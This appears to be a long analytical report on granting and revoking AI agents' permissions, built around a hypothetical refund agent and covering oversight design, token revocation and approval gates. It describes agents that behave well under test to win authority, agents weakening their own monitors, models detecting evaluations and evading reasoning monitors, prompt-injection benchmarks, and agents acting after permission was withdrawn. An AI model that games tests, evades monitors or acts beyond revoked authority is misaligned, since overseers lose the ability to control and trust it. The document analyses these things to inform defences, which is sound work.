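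Cancer researchers have also begun to doubt that the highest tolerable dose is the right goal. Some newer drugs work just as well at lower doses, and since 2021 the FDA has encouraged companies, through Project Optimus, to look for the best balance of benefit and harm. The shop should weigh level 5 in the same way. If only 2% of claims are above $500, raising the limit to $5,000 would save staff little time and make the largest possible mistake ten times as large.

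The comparison with drugs is weakest on the most important point, because an AI agent, unlike a drug, might respond to being tested. Researchers can also usually assume that a drug's risk rises steadily with the dose, and continual reassessment relies on that assumption to use results at one dose to estimate the risk at another. The refund agent's failure rate might instead stay flat up to $200 and then jump, because organised fraud becomes profitable at that amount. A curve fitted to smaller refunds would miss the jump. Unlike toxicities, failures can also spread, since a fraudster who finds a trick can repeat it and sell it to others.

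### An agent that waits

The agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research has warned that models increasingly recognise tests. In the worst case, an agent would behave well while it had little authority in order to get more, and then misuse it.

A clean record is almost no evidence against this. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is waiting for a higher limit. An honest agent and a waiting one would both issue 3,000 correct $50 refunds, so the record hardly changes the odds:

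$$\frac{P(\text{waiting} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{waiting})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{waiting})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{honest})} \approx \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 1$$

Small steps don't solve the problem either, because a patient agent could behave well at every step until the last.

Nobody knows how likely such an agent is. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a program approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, it wrote that it wasn't seeing models pursue their own goals in practice. The incidents in its log came from agents that were too eager to finish a task. But OpenAI still has no satisfying explanation for the October cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring, so Anthropic's earlier experience isn't enough to dismiss the possibility.

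The deception can also come from someone other than the agent. Zhang and Zhang worry that whoever benefits from a promotion can manufacture the evidence for it. For example, a supplier that charges the shop for every refund could tune the agent to do well during the trial. They propose keeping the evidence separate from the ceiling on the agent's authority. The evidence helps to predict how well the agent will handle more authority, and the ceiling limits what it can do if the prediction is wrong. The evidence can then be imperfect, as long as a good record can't remove the ceiling. AWS's top tier, which gives full access with only a later audit, would not meet this condition unless some other fixed limit remained.

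Research on AI control studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be trying to cause harm. The shop can start with the simpler question of whether it could bear the loss if the agent used all of its new authority against it. It probably could with a $5,000 cap on unverified refunds, but without a cap, a night at level 4 could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### How users extend an agent's autonomy

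Most users give an agent more freedom without following a procedure like this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

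That interpretation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the data. Manual approval was the default for these users, so some may have needed time to find the setting they preferred. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average without anyone changing their mind. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Software is easier to test than most work, so the same habits could be riskier in other fields.

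Data from Anthropic's other customers suggest that supervision declines as tasks get more complex. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that gave Claude more authority, with no trial period or expiry date, by letting some commands run without asking. Many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

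Anthropic also commissioned a study of how well people review requests. The 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. At one point, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary request, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But the decline over a session is what one would expect from other studies of approval fatigue.

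In an earlier test, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar but more damaging one. A shop risks the same error if it gives an agent a $500 refund limit because the agent handled 3,000 $50 refunds well.

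Developers say they want tighter limits than their habits suggest. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers asked developers what an agent would need before they gave it more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of answers, and 59% asked for an agent whose actions they could limit, observe or reverse. One developer wanted to decide exactly what the agent could do "without having to supervise every action". A ceiling and an exposure cap would provide roughly that, but a stream of permission requests doesn't. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also concludes from earlier research that asking users for permission doesn't ensure that they understand the request.

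### Who should decide

Loosening an agent's permissions usually saves money sooner than it causes visible harm. If staff spend five minutes on each of 200 claims a day, promoting the agent to level 4 saves about 17 hours of work daily. The head of customer service will see the savings within a month. Losses from fraud may take longer to appear, and may show up in the finance department's accounts.

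Companies that sell agents have a similar incentive. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to code). That figure may overstate the benefit, because the most productive developers could have adopted auto mode first. Still, it will make it hard for a product manager to argue for more approvals.

The obvious safeguard is to have someone outside the product team set the ceiling and decide when to loosen the agent's permissions. In the refund example, the head of customer service has a bonus that depends on quick refunds, so the finance director could set the ceiling instead and decide on every promotion below it. Customer service would supply the evidence and could still lower the agent's level at any time. The FDA suggests a similar separation for some adaptive trials, with an independent group deciding whether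 a planned change should go ahead. *The Digital Apprentice* requires a recorded human authorisation for each promotion and grants autonomy separately for each skill. The finance director could likewise promote the agent for refunds on missing parcels but not on broken laptops.

An outside decision-maker can be too cautious, however, because other people have to deal with the delays. Too much caution can also be unsafe. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. Similarly, if the finance director refuses every promotion, tired staff at the shop may start approving the agent's drafts unread, which in effect gives it a higher level of authority.

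The finance director should therefore agree to the conditions before the trial starts. They might be that no more than one of 300 verified refunds chosen at random was wrongful, with a decision due within a week. If the agent meets them and the director still refuses, the director should have to give the reason in writing.

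## Making a changed permission take effect

When the clerk lowers the refund agent from level 4 to level 2, the change has no effect until the payment service acts on it. Until then, the agent may still hold a credential that the service accepts, and refunds it has already requested may be waiting in a queue. Security engineers have worked on both problems for decades, but mostly for human employees, who can do much less in five minutes than an agent can.

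### From roles to continuous checks

Many organisations attach permissions to roles, so that everyone in "customer service" can read orders and everyone in "finance" can pay refunds. The refund agent's six levels are in effect six roles. Roles are easy to administer but coarse, because giving one agent an unusual limit means creating a new role.

Attribute-based access control instead bases each decision on facts about the user, the resource and the circumstances. A rule might allow refunds up to $50 on orders less than 30 days old. The decision can change from one day to the next without anyone editing the rule, but a system that evaluates the rule only when access begins will keep applying its original decision.

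Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu addressed this in 2004 with a model called usage control. As Shajari summarises it, the system can decide again whether to allow a use while it is in progress, and the facts behind that decision can change during the use. For example, each payment could reduce the refund agent's daily allowance, and the system would withdraw the permission when the allowance ran out.

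NIST, the US standards agency, took a related approach in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). Under zero trust, the system doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. It grants access to individual resources using current information about whoever is asking.

Most of these designs separate the enforcement point from a policy decision point, which decides whether a request is acceptable. In the shop, the decision point holds the agent's current level, so the clerk can change it in one place even if several services must enforce it.

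Separating the decision point from the enforcement point also creates new ways to fail. An enforcement point that caches an old answer will apply the old permission level. If it can't reach the decision point, it has to either block everything, which stops refunds, or allow everything, which makes revocation useless during the outage. An enforcement point also controls only the route it sits on, so a block at the payment service won't stop the agent from issuing store credit through a marketing tool.

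### Credentials, expiry and signals

A service recognises an agent by its credential, and a poorly chosen credential can make the agent's access hard to revoke. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that companies are repeating old mistakes with agents. Some give an agent a permanent key with broad access, and anyone who copies the key can use it. Others let the agent work through an employee's account. If the refund agent worked this way, the shop couldn't cut it off without locking out the employee, and the logs wouldn't show which of them had paid a refund.

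A token is a signed record of what its holder may do and until when. The payment service can verify the signature by itself, which makes the check fast. But it also means a token can keep working until it expires, even after the clerk revokes the permission, because revocation doesn't change the token. Short-lived tokens are safer because they shorten this period.

An organisation can also grant access only when a task needs it. The refund agent would have no permission to pay while it read a complaint, and would then receive permission to refund one order within the next 30 seconds. NIST notes that this just-in-time access is still far from universal.

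Waiting for a permission to expire may be too slow. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, gives the example of a token that is valid for an hour and whose holder loses their job after 40 minutes. The usual login standards provide no way to warn the service that accepts the token. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) provides standard messages between systems for this purpose. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) includes "robotic users" among those whose access a receiving system can reduce.

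The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, approved CAEP in September 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* describes two companion standards, one for delivering the messages and one for reporting changes to an account's security. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for different companies' products to work together. The profile covers revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer meet security rules. It doesn't cover spending limits, so a shop that relied on it alone might have to end the agent's session and make it log in again at the lower level. Signals can also get lost, which is a good reason to keep the expiry time short even with CAEP.

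NIST has not yet produced a finished guide to this for agents. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public whether authorisation policies can be "dynamically updated when an agent context changes" and how to give an agent as little access as possible when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

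NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, links to a summary of those comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* and invites more on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) In October, Booth (2026) published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST (2026) announced on 15 September that more general guidance on protecting tokens is final. The guidance includes recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

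The agent project will start with agents inside a company's own systems. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the project won't yet help the shop deal with customers who send their own agents to claim refunds.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the refund agent is at level 3 and issues 40 refunds a minute during a busy sale. Its credential lasts five minutes, and the payment service checks only the signature and the expiry time. If the clerk revokes the permission just after a renewal, the agent can issue another 200 refunds, worth up to $10,000. If revocations come at random moments, the average is half that. In general, for $r$ refunds a minute, a credential with $T$ minutes left and a limit of $m$ dollars per refund, the largest possible loss is

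$$L_{\max} = r \times T \times m$$

| Credential lasts for | Most refunds after revocation | Largest loss at level 3 | Renewals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,400 | $120,000 | 24 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | $10,000 | 288 |
| 30 seconds | 20 | $1,000 | 2,880 |
| 1 refund | 1 | $50 | 57,600 |

At level 4 the losses would be ten times as large. A limit on the number of uses also helps, because it holds however fast the agent works. The sample banking policy in *AGENTCAP* combines a time limit with a use limit, allowing one payment within 30 seconds.

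Frequent renewal needs little computing. *AGENTCAP* reports a median of 67 millionths of a second to issue a token and 80 to verify one. The main drawback is that agents depend on the service that issues the tokens. If that service fails for a minute, an agent with 30-second tokens stops, while one with five-minute tokens may be able to carry on. The service also has to look up the agent's current permission level at each renewal. If it renews tokens without checking, an agent can keep a revoked permission indefinitely, even with 30-second tokens.

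For many shops, waiting for a person to respond to an alert will cause more delay than the credential. The response may take half an hour, during which the agent issues 1,200 refunds. Shortening the lifetime of its tokens from five minutes to 30 seconds prevents at most 180 refunds.

### Approvals that wait in a queue

An agent's new credential doesn't affect refunds that the system approved under the old one. Say an agent at level 4 gets a $400 refund approved at 10 a.m., and the payment waits for the bank's evening run. The clerk lowers the agent to level 3 at 2 p.m. If the program that handles the queue doesn't recheck the refunds in it, the $400 still goes out at 6 p.m.

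Shajari prevents this with a version number that increases every time the agent's authority changes. In his example, a trading agent's order gets approval under version 41 and enters a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, and the version becomes 42. The enforcement point compares the two numbers, rejects the order and requires a complete new approval under version 42. Nobody edited the trading policy, so a system that revoked approvals only after a policy edit would have let the order through.

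An order can be rejected even if the agent's current permissions allow it. A $30 refund in the shop's queue would carry the old version number, but it would pass a new check because level 3 allows it. The number also increases when the clerk gives the agent more authority, so that change sends the whole queue back for checking too. A program can recheck 300 refunds almost instantly, but a person who spends a minute on each would need five hours.

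The grounds for one action can disappear while the agent's authority stays the same, as when a customer phones to withdraw the complaint that led to a refund. Shajari provides an optional second version number for the facts behind an individual approval, so that the system can stop that refund without stopping others.

In Shajari's scripted tests, the gateway rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. The tests didn't cover cases where the agent's authority changes after the gateway checks the number but before the broker executes the order. That gap may last only milliseconds, but if an agent makes thousands of payments, a change will eventually fall within it.

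### Checking at the moment of effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes COMMITGATE, a design that closes the gap by making the final check and the action a single operation. A program first looks for a valid approval. The service that makes the change then checks again as it writes the change to its database, so nothing can come between the check and the write. Santos-Grueiro first published the design in July 2026 and has since revised it.

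For a refund, the check would cover five things:

- someone has approved this exact refund and hasn't withdrawn the approval;
- the facts behind the approval, such as the contents of the order, haven't changed;
- any earlier step, such as the warehouse confirming the return, is complete;
- the amount and recipient match what the person approved;
- the process that led to the request is still open, so nobody has cancelled the claim.

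All five conditions have to hold for the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a refund, and the customer then changes the order. A second manager approves the refund for the changed order but later withdraws that approval. If the system checks each condition separately, it finds an approval that nobody has withdrawn (the first) and an approval that matches the current order (the second), so it would pay a refund that no one currently approves.

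Similar faults exist in real products, although Santos-Grueiro found two approvals being mixed only in cases he constructed. He collected 17 security advisories about faults that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the agent did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments the user hadn't seen. In the other five, the approval still applied after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting a script the user had approved. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection is poor evidence of how common these faults are.

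The main experiment tested whether agents would notice a change by themselves. Five models performed 18 simulated office tasks under instructions that allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and others had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with a completed task and an unauthorised change when no final check was in place:

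| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable has fewer runs because its provider's cybersecurity filter refused the rest.)

The agents couldn't have discovered some of the changes without a signal, so these numbers don't measure disobedience. How often they used the status tool is more revealing. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but every other model did so in fewer than half. A shop should therefore tell its agent about a new limit instead of expecting it to check.

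But even a cooperative agent can't obey a notice that arrives too late. In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and published the results. In some runs, the owner revoked their permission to publish to the live version without telling them. A service that checked only whether the code was current accepted all 12 publications in those runs. With COMMITGATE, the service accepted none of them, and it still accepted all 12 in the runs without a revocation.

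Ordinary benchmarks can miss this failure. Santos-Grueiro also revoked permission just before the agent's first change in three existing customer service tasks. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full credit because it checks only the final state of the database.

Checking an approval and acting on it in a single operation is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments. In 300 runs with separate services, a final check caught approvals that the owner had already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn just after it. COMMITGATE blocked the action in both cases. Its approval service issues a single-use, short-lived reservation for one exact action, and the other service uses up the reservation as it makes the change.

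A reservation can stay valid after a revocation, so there is still some delay. If the refund agent pays 40 refunds a minute and each reservation lasts ten seconds, about seven reservations, worth up to $350 at level 3, could be outstanding when the clerk acts. The 300 runs didn't test this case, since every revocation came before the approval service had issued a reservation.

Much shorter reservations can expire before anyone uses them. In one setup with 16 workers, almost none finished within a tenth of a second when they shared a single program, but more than 95% did when each had its own. If all 16 tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the others' approvals outdated. That is the correct result, but someone has to redo the other 15 changes.

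COMMITGATE added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. A service that made the same checks itself was equally safe, so a shop could adopt the principle without this software. Either way, the protection depends on the rules being enforced. If the shop forgets to list "the goods came back" as a condition, the system will follow its rules and still approve refunds for goods that customers kept. The finding that COMMITGATE allowed no unauthorised changes was partly guaranteed by the test design, because the software and the scoring applied the same rules.

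Any system that checks every action also needs a policy for unclear cases. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks again before each action with consequences and blocks the action if the risk remains unclear. On one benchmark, it stopped 301 of 303 violations but also blocked 54 of 56 acceptable tasks. A refund agent under such a system would be safe mainly because the system would block almost everything it tried to do, including legitimate refunds.

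### Authority passed to other agents

Revoking permissions is harder when an agent delegates work to other agents. Suppose the refund agent gives some of its claims to three other agents, each with its own credential. If the clerk lowers only the refund agent's permission level, the other three may keep paying refunds.

In *AGENTCAP*, an agent can pass on part of its authority but never more than it has. A token covers an action $a$ on a resource $r$, with a budget of $b$ uses, an expiry time $e$ and a number $d$ that limits how many more times agents can pass it on. A helper's token, marked with a prime, has to satisfy

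$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

Say the refund agent can issue 20 refunds in the next five minutes and its token has $d = 2$. The agent can give a helper permission to issue five refunds within two minutes, with $d = 1$. The helper can pass some of those five to one more agent, which can't pass them any further. None of them can turn a permission to pay refunds into a permission to change customers' addresses.

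Each time a helper uses its token, the gateway checks every link in the chain back to the original token. If the clerk revokes the refund agent's token, every token derived from it stops working at its next use. The check takes about 0.15 milliseconds for a chain of three. Agents can still send one another messages, but a message gives the recipient no authority.

The published rule may not limit the total refunded, because it compares each helper's budget with the original separately. An agent allowed 20 refunds could give 20 to each of three helpers, or 60 in all, unless the gateway also deducts the helpers' refunds from the original budget. A shop would need to check whether the gateway does this before relying on the budget to cap its losses.

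In controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. The larger benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test something else: whether instructions hidden in text can make an agent take a harmful action. The last column shows how much the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell when there was no attack:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeed without *AGENTCAP* | Attacks that succeed with it | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
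|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only tried to make the agent write something, which a check on its tools can't prevent. For example, a refund agent could still falsely tell a customer that the money was on its way. The other successful attacks exploited details that the policy had left unprotected.

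On AgentDojo, agents using GPT-4o completed 78% of ordinary tasks with *AGENTCAP* and 68% with Progent, an earlier system in which a model writes the rules for each task. Progent often blocked legitimate requests because its rules didn't cover them. *AGENTCAP* used policies written by hand from descriptions of the tools and tasks, and a company would have to write policies for its own tools and keep them up to date. *AGENTCAP* also ran each test only once.

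The benchmarks have not yet tested adaptive attackers, harmful text that an agent stores and uses in a later session, or delegation between organisations. They also don't withdraw a permission while an honest agent is halfway through a job.

### Stopping a task halfway

To settle a claim, the refund agent might cancel the replacement order, pay the refund and then mark the claim as closed. If it loses permission after the first step, the customer gets neither the goods nor the money. If it loses permission after the second, the claim still looks open, and staff may pay it again. Losing permission abruptly can do more damage for other agents. A trading agent that has bought one half of a balanced position may be unable to buy the other, and a coding agent may leave a database half converted to a new format.

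Stopping the agent mid-claim is still right if it is doing enough harm. Suppose it settles 40 claims a minute and each takes 30 seconds, so about 20 are in progress at any moment. Stopping them all leaves staff with 20 claims to sort out, which takes 100 minutes at five minutes each. Letting the agent finish them costs at most $1,000 at level 3. If one in ten is wrongful and the average refund is $30, the expected loss is $60. But if an attacker is choosing the recipients, all 20 may be wrongful, and the shop should stop the agent at once.

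The response can therefore have several grades:

| Response | What stops | What continues | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish and stop | New claims | Claims already in progress | The error rate is rising slowly |
| Hold payments | All payments | Reading orders and drafting refunds | The agent may be misjudging claims |
| Cut off | Everything | Nothing | Someone else may be directing the agent |

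"Finish and stop" needs its own limit, or an agent could keep its authority by never finishing. A permission that covers only the 20 open claims and expires after a minute would be enough. COMMITGATE's reservations work similarly, but for single actions.

Rollback means undoing the completed steps, for instance by reinstating the replacement order. The agent may not be able to do this, since it has just lost its permissions, and the shop may not trust it with the job. A separate program with its own credential can do it instead, using a record of each step the agent took. Some steps are impossible to undo. The shop can ask for a wrongful refund back but can't count on getting it, and a customer will remember an email that promised money. Putting such steps as late as possible helps because most interruptions will then come before them.

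The shop should also decide in advance on a safe state for each kind of task. For a refund, this could mean that the original order stands, the shop has paid nothing out, and a named employee is responsible for the claim. Doing nothing isn't always safe. A trading agent with a large position in a falling market may lose more if it can't trade at all, so its safe state might allow only orders that reduce the position.

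Agents can often reach a safe state themselves if someone has told them what it is. In the coding test, the release instructions named a separate test version where the agents could publish if they lost permission to publish to the live one. After COMMITGATE refused the publications for which permission had been silently revoked, the three models published to the test version in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

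They were less consistent in the office tasks, where they had to work out a permitted way forward. In the 42 runs per model where one existed, GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 and Sonnet in only 16. In another 66 runs per model, none existed and the agent had to stop. An agent that always looks for another way forward is therefore also a risk, and the fallback needs its own permission, which the clerk can also revoke.

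The shop can find the points in a task where revoking the agent's permission is dangerous by revoking it after each step of a test claim. Staff then check what has happened to the order, the money and the customer's record.

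## Live revision compared with fixed approval before deployment

Changing permissions while an agent works causes problems with half-finished claims, outdated approvals and tokens held by other agents. An organisation could avoid most of these problems with fixed approval.

### What fixed approval does well

If the refund agent never gets permission to delete order records, it can't delete them, however slow its monitor is. An observer can tighten permissions only after seeing some evidence, and for some actions the first evidence is the damage.

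A fixed approval is also easy to audit. To check whether the agent was allowed to pay a $400 refund on 3 March, an auditor compares the payment with one page of permissions. Under live revision, the auditor has to establish which level of authority the agent had at that minute, what evidence led to that level and which version of the rule applied. Shajari's design keeps a record of how each change in authority and each decision came about, so the auditor can answer these questions. But somebody has to build and store that record, and the auditor has to understand it.

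Fixed approval also makes responsibility clearer, because one person signs. When a wrongful refund follows a live change, the cause might be the clerk's decision to promote the agent, a threshold that an engineer chose, a monitor from an outside supplier or the finance director's ceiling. Each party can blame the others. A charter can assign the decisions in advance, though it will miss some.

People grow less careful as they review more requests, but a fixed limit in the payment service blocks the 500th excessive refund as reliably as the first. It also keeps working if the agent weakens its monitor, as OpenAI's agents did in October, because the limit doesn't depend on the monitor.

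However, the pressure may just move to the approval meeting. If the next review is a year away, the head of customer service has one chance to get a high limit, and so has a strong reason to ask for more than the agent needs today.

### What tests before release miss

Live revision is attractive mainly because approval rests on tests, which don't cover every case. The shop can test the refund agent on every kind of claim its staff have seen, but fraudsters will invent new ones once they know how the agent responds. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, saying that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

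A fixed limit also has to suit every condition the agent will meet. With a single limit, the owner of Shajari's simulated trading agent would have had to choose between wasting the agent's ability on most days and taking too much risk on the worst days.

Some agents also change themselves after release. Shajari points to research systems that rewrite their own instructions, memory and skills while they work. In another system, training moves behaviour that once depended on the surrounding software into the model. An organisation could require a new approval after every change, but an agent that learns daily would then always be under review.

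### When the model recognises the test

A test is weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is a test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may tempt it to go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the test, and the score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In the same September update, OpenAI advised reading its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

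The problem got worse in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, describes more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Detecting a test is harmless if the model behaves the same anyway, so these findings don't show that Astra is hiding anything, but they do make a good result harder to interpret.

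Some invented numbers show how much harder. Suppose 5% of agents like the shop's are unsound, and a test catches 90% of the unsound ones when they don't recognise it. Sound agents always pass. After a pass, the chance that the agent is unsound falls from 5% to about 0.5%:

$$P(\text{unsound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%$$

If unsound agents recognise the test half the time and then behave perfectly, the test catches only 45% of them instead of 90%. An agent that passes then has a 2.8% chance of being unsound, more than five times the chance if unsound agents never recognised the test.

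Agents' ability to recognize tests is often used as an argument for watching them at work. It is a good argument, because real customers' claims don't have to be made to look real. But the second finding about GPT-6.2 Astra counts against live revision too. An observer who relies on the agent's written reasoning will miss more if the agent gets better at evading monitors that read it. The clerk would do better to rely on payments, returned goods and random audits, which don't depend on how the agent explains itself.

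### Ninety days at level 5

The choice between the two designs depends partly on how quickly the observer catches a problem, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose the shop is considering level 5, where the agent can pay refunds up to $5,000, for the next 90 days. If the agent is sound, level 5 saves $1,000 a day compared with level 4. There is a 5% chance that the agent is unsound, in which case level 5 saves nothing and loses $50,000 a day (ten refunds at the limit) until someone catches the problem.

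The expected gain is $0.95 \times 90 \times \$1{,}000 = \$85{,}500$. Each day of detection delay costs an expected $0.05 \times \$50{,}000 = \$2{,}500$. The grant therefore pays only if the shop catches problems within about 34 days. In general, with a chance $p$ that the agent is unsound, a daily saving $B$, a period of $T$ days and a daily loss $L$, the break-even delay is

$$D^* = \frac{(1-p)\,B\,T}{p\,L}$$

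The same figures allow a direct comparison of the shop's options:

| Option | Expected result over 90 days |
|---|---|
| Stay at level 4 | $0 |
| Level 5 with no observer | −$139,500 |
| Level 5 with a formal review after 30 days | $10,500 |
| Level 5 with an observer who needs 10 days | $60,500 |
| Level 5 with an observer who needs 1 day | $83,000 |

The third row shows fixed approval with an early review, assuming the review is certain to find the problem. This still does better than staying at level 4. Live revision and fixed approval differ only in degree here, because a formal review does the same job as an observer, but much more slowly.

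With a delay of 72 days, as with the false police tip, the shop would lose an expected $94,500.

All of these inputs are guesses, so it matters how far the answer moves when they change:

| Change to the original case | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 34.2 days |
| 1% chance that the agent is unsound | More than 90 days |
| 10% chance that the agent is unsound | 16.2 days |
| Loss of $10,000 a day | More than 90 days |
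| Loss of $200,000 a day | 8.6 days |
| Saving of $200 a day | 6.8 days |
| Observer costs $300 a day | 23.4 days |
| False alarms suspend a sound agent one day in ten | 30.8 days |

Where the break-even delay is more than 90 days, the grant is worthwhile even if nobody catches the problem. Good testing can raise the delay above that threshold. If the agent passes a test that it can't recognise as a test, the chance that it is unsound is 0.5%, and level 5 is worthwhile without an observer. If it could recognise the test half the time, the chance is 2.8%, and the shop needs an observer who catches problems within about 62 days.

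Even a year of testing before deployment can't detect a fault that develops later. Suppose the 5% is instead the chance that a sound agent goes wrong on a random day during the 90. The break-even delay rises to about 48 days, because the agent is useful until it goes wrong and then has less time left to do damage.

The average delay also obscures how much of the expected loss comes from agents the observer never catches. If the observer catches nine in ten unsound agents in two days and misses the tenth for the whole 90-day period, the average delay is 10.8 days ($0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 90$), but the missed agent accounts for five sixths of the expected loss. Halving the share of missed agents would reduce the average to 6.4 days, while halving the time to catch the others would reduce it only to 9.9.

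### A loss that nobody can reverse

So far, every loss has grown with time, so faster detection has always helped. Now suppose that paying large refunds requires access to customers' bank details, and that an unsound agent would leak them all on its first day. If the leak costs the shop $C$, the break-even delay becomes

$$D^* = \frac{1}{L}\left[\frac{(1-p)\,B\,T}{p} - C\right]$$

If the leak costs $500,000, the shop has 24 days instead of 34 to catch the agent. If it costs more than $1.71 million, even an observer who stopped the agent immediately after the leak would be too late to make the grant worthwhile. The shop would then need to prevent the leak by approving level 5 without direct access to the bank details, perhaps by having a separate program fill in the account number.

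A grant can also have a positive expected value and still risk ruining the shop. With the original figures and a 25-day delay, the grant has an expected profit of $23,000 but a 5% chance of losing the shop $1.25 million, so a shop with $1 million in reserve should refuse it.

### Approving early and studying later

Critics of live revision can object that a promise to monitor an agent makes the initial approval laxer, because approvers can answer any doubt by saying that the observer will be watching and can reduce the agent's permissions later.

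A shop can justifiably relax its approval standard somewhat if an observer will be watching the agent. In the calculation above, a shop with no observer should refuse level 5 if the chance of an unsound agent is more than about 2%. With an observer who catches problems in five days, it could accept a chance of up to 26%. But relaxing the standard is a mistake if the observer turns out not to be there. Suppose the shop accepts a 20% chance because someone has promised detection within five days. It expects to gain $22,000, but if detection takes 45 days, the expected result is a loss of $378,000.

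The FDA has made this bargain with drug companies since 1992. It grants some drugs accelerated approval based on a stand-in measure, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that the company later confirms a real benefit to patients. The confirmation is often late. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 such approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and that about a third of the 104 had passed their planned completion date.

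The results have also been mixed. In a 2024 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better for only 20 of these uses, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval. The later check, it seems, can also become lax once a product is in use.

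Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, is one example of the delay. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. The confirmatory trial, published in 2019, found no benefit, but the company contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. The trial result took eight years and the withdrawal took another four, so a faster trial alone wouldn't have eliminated the delay.

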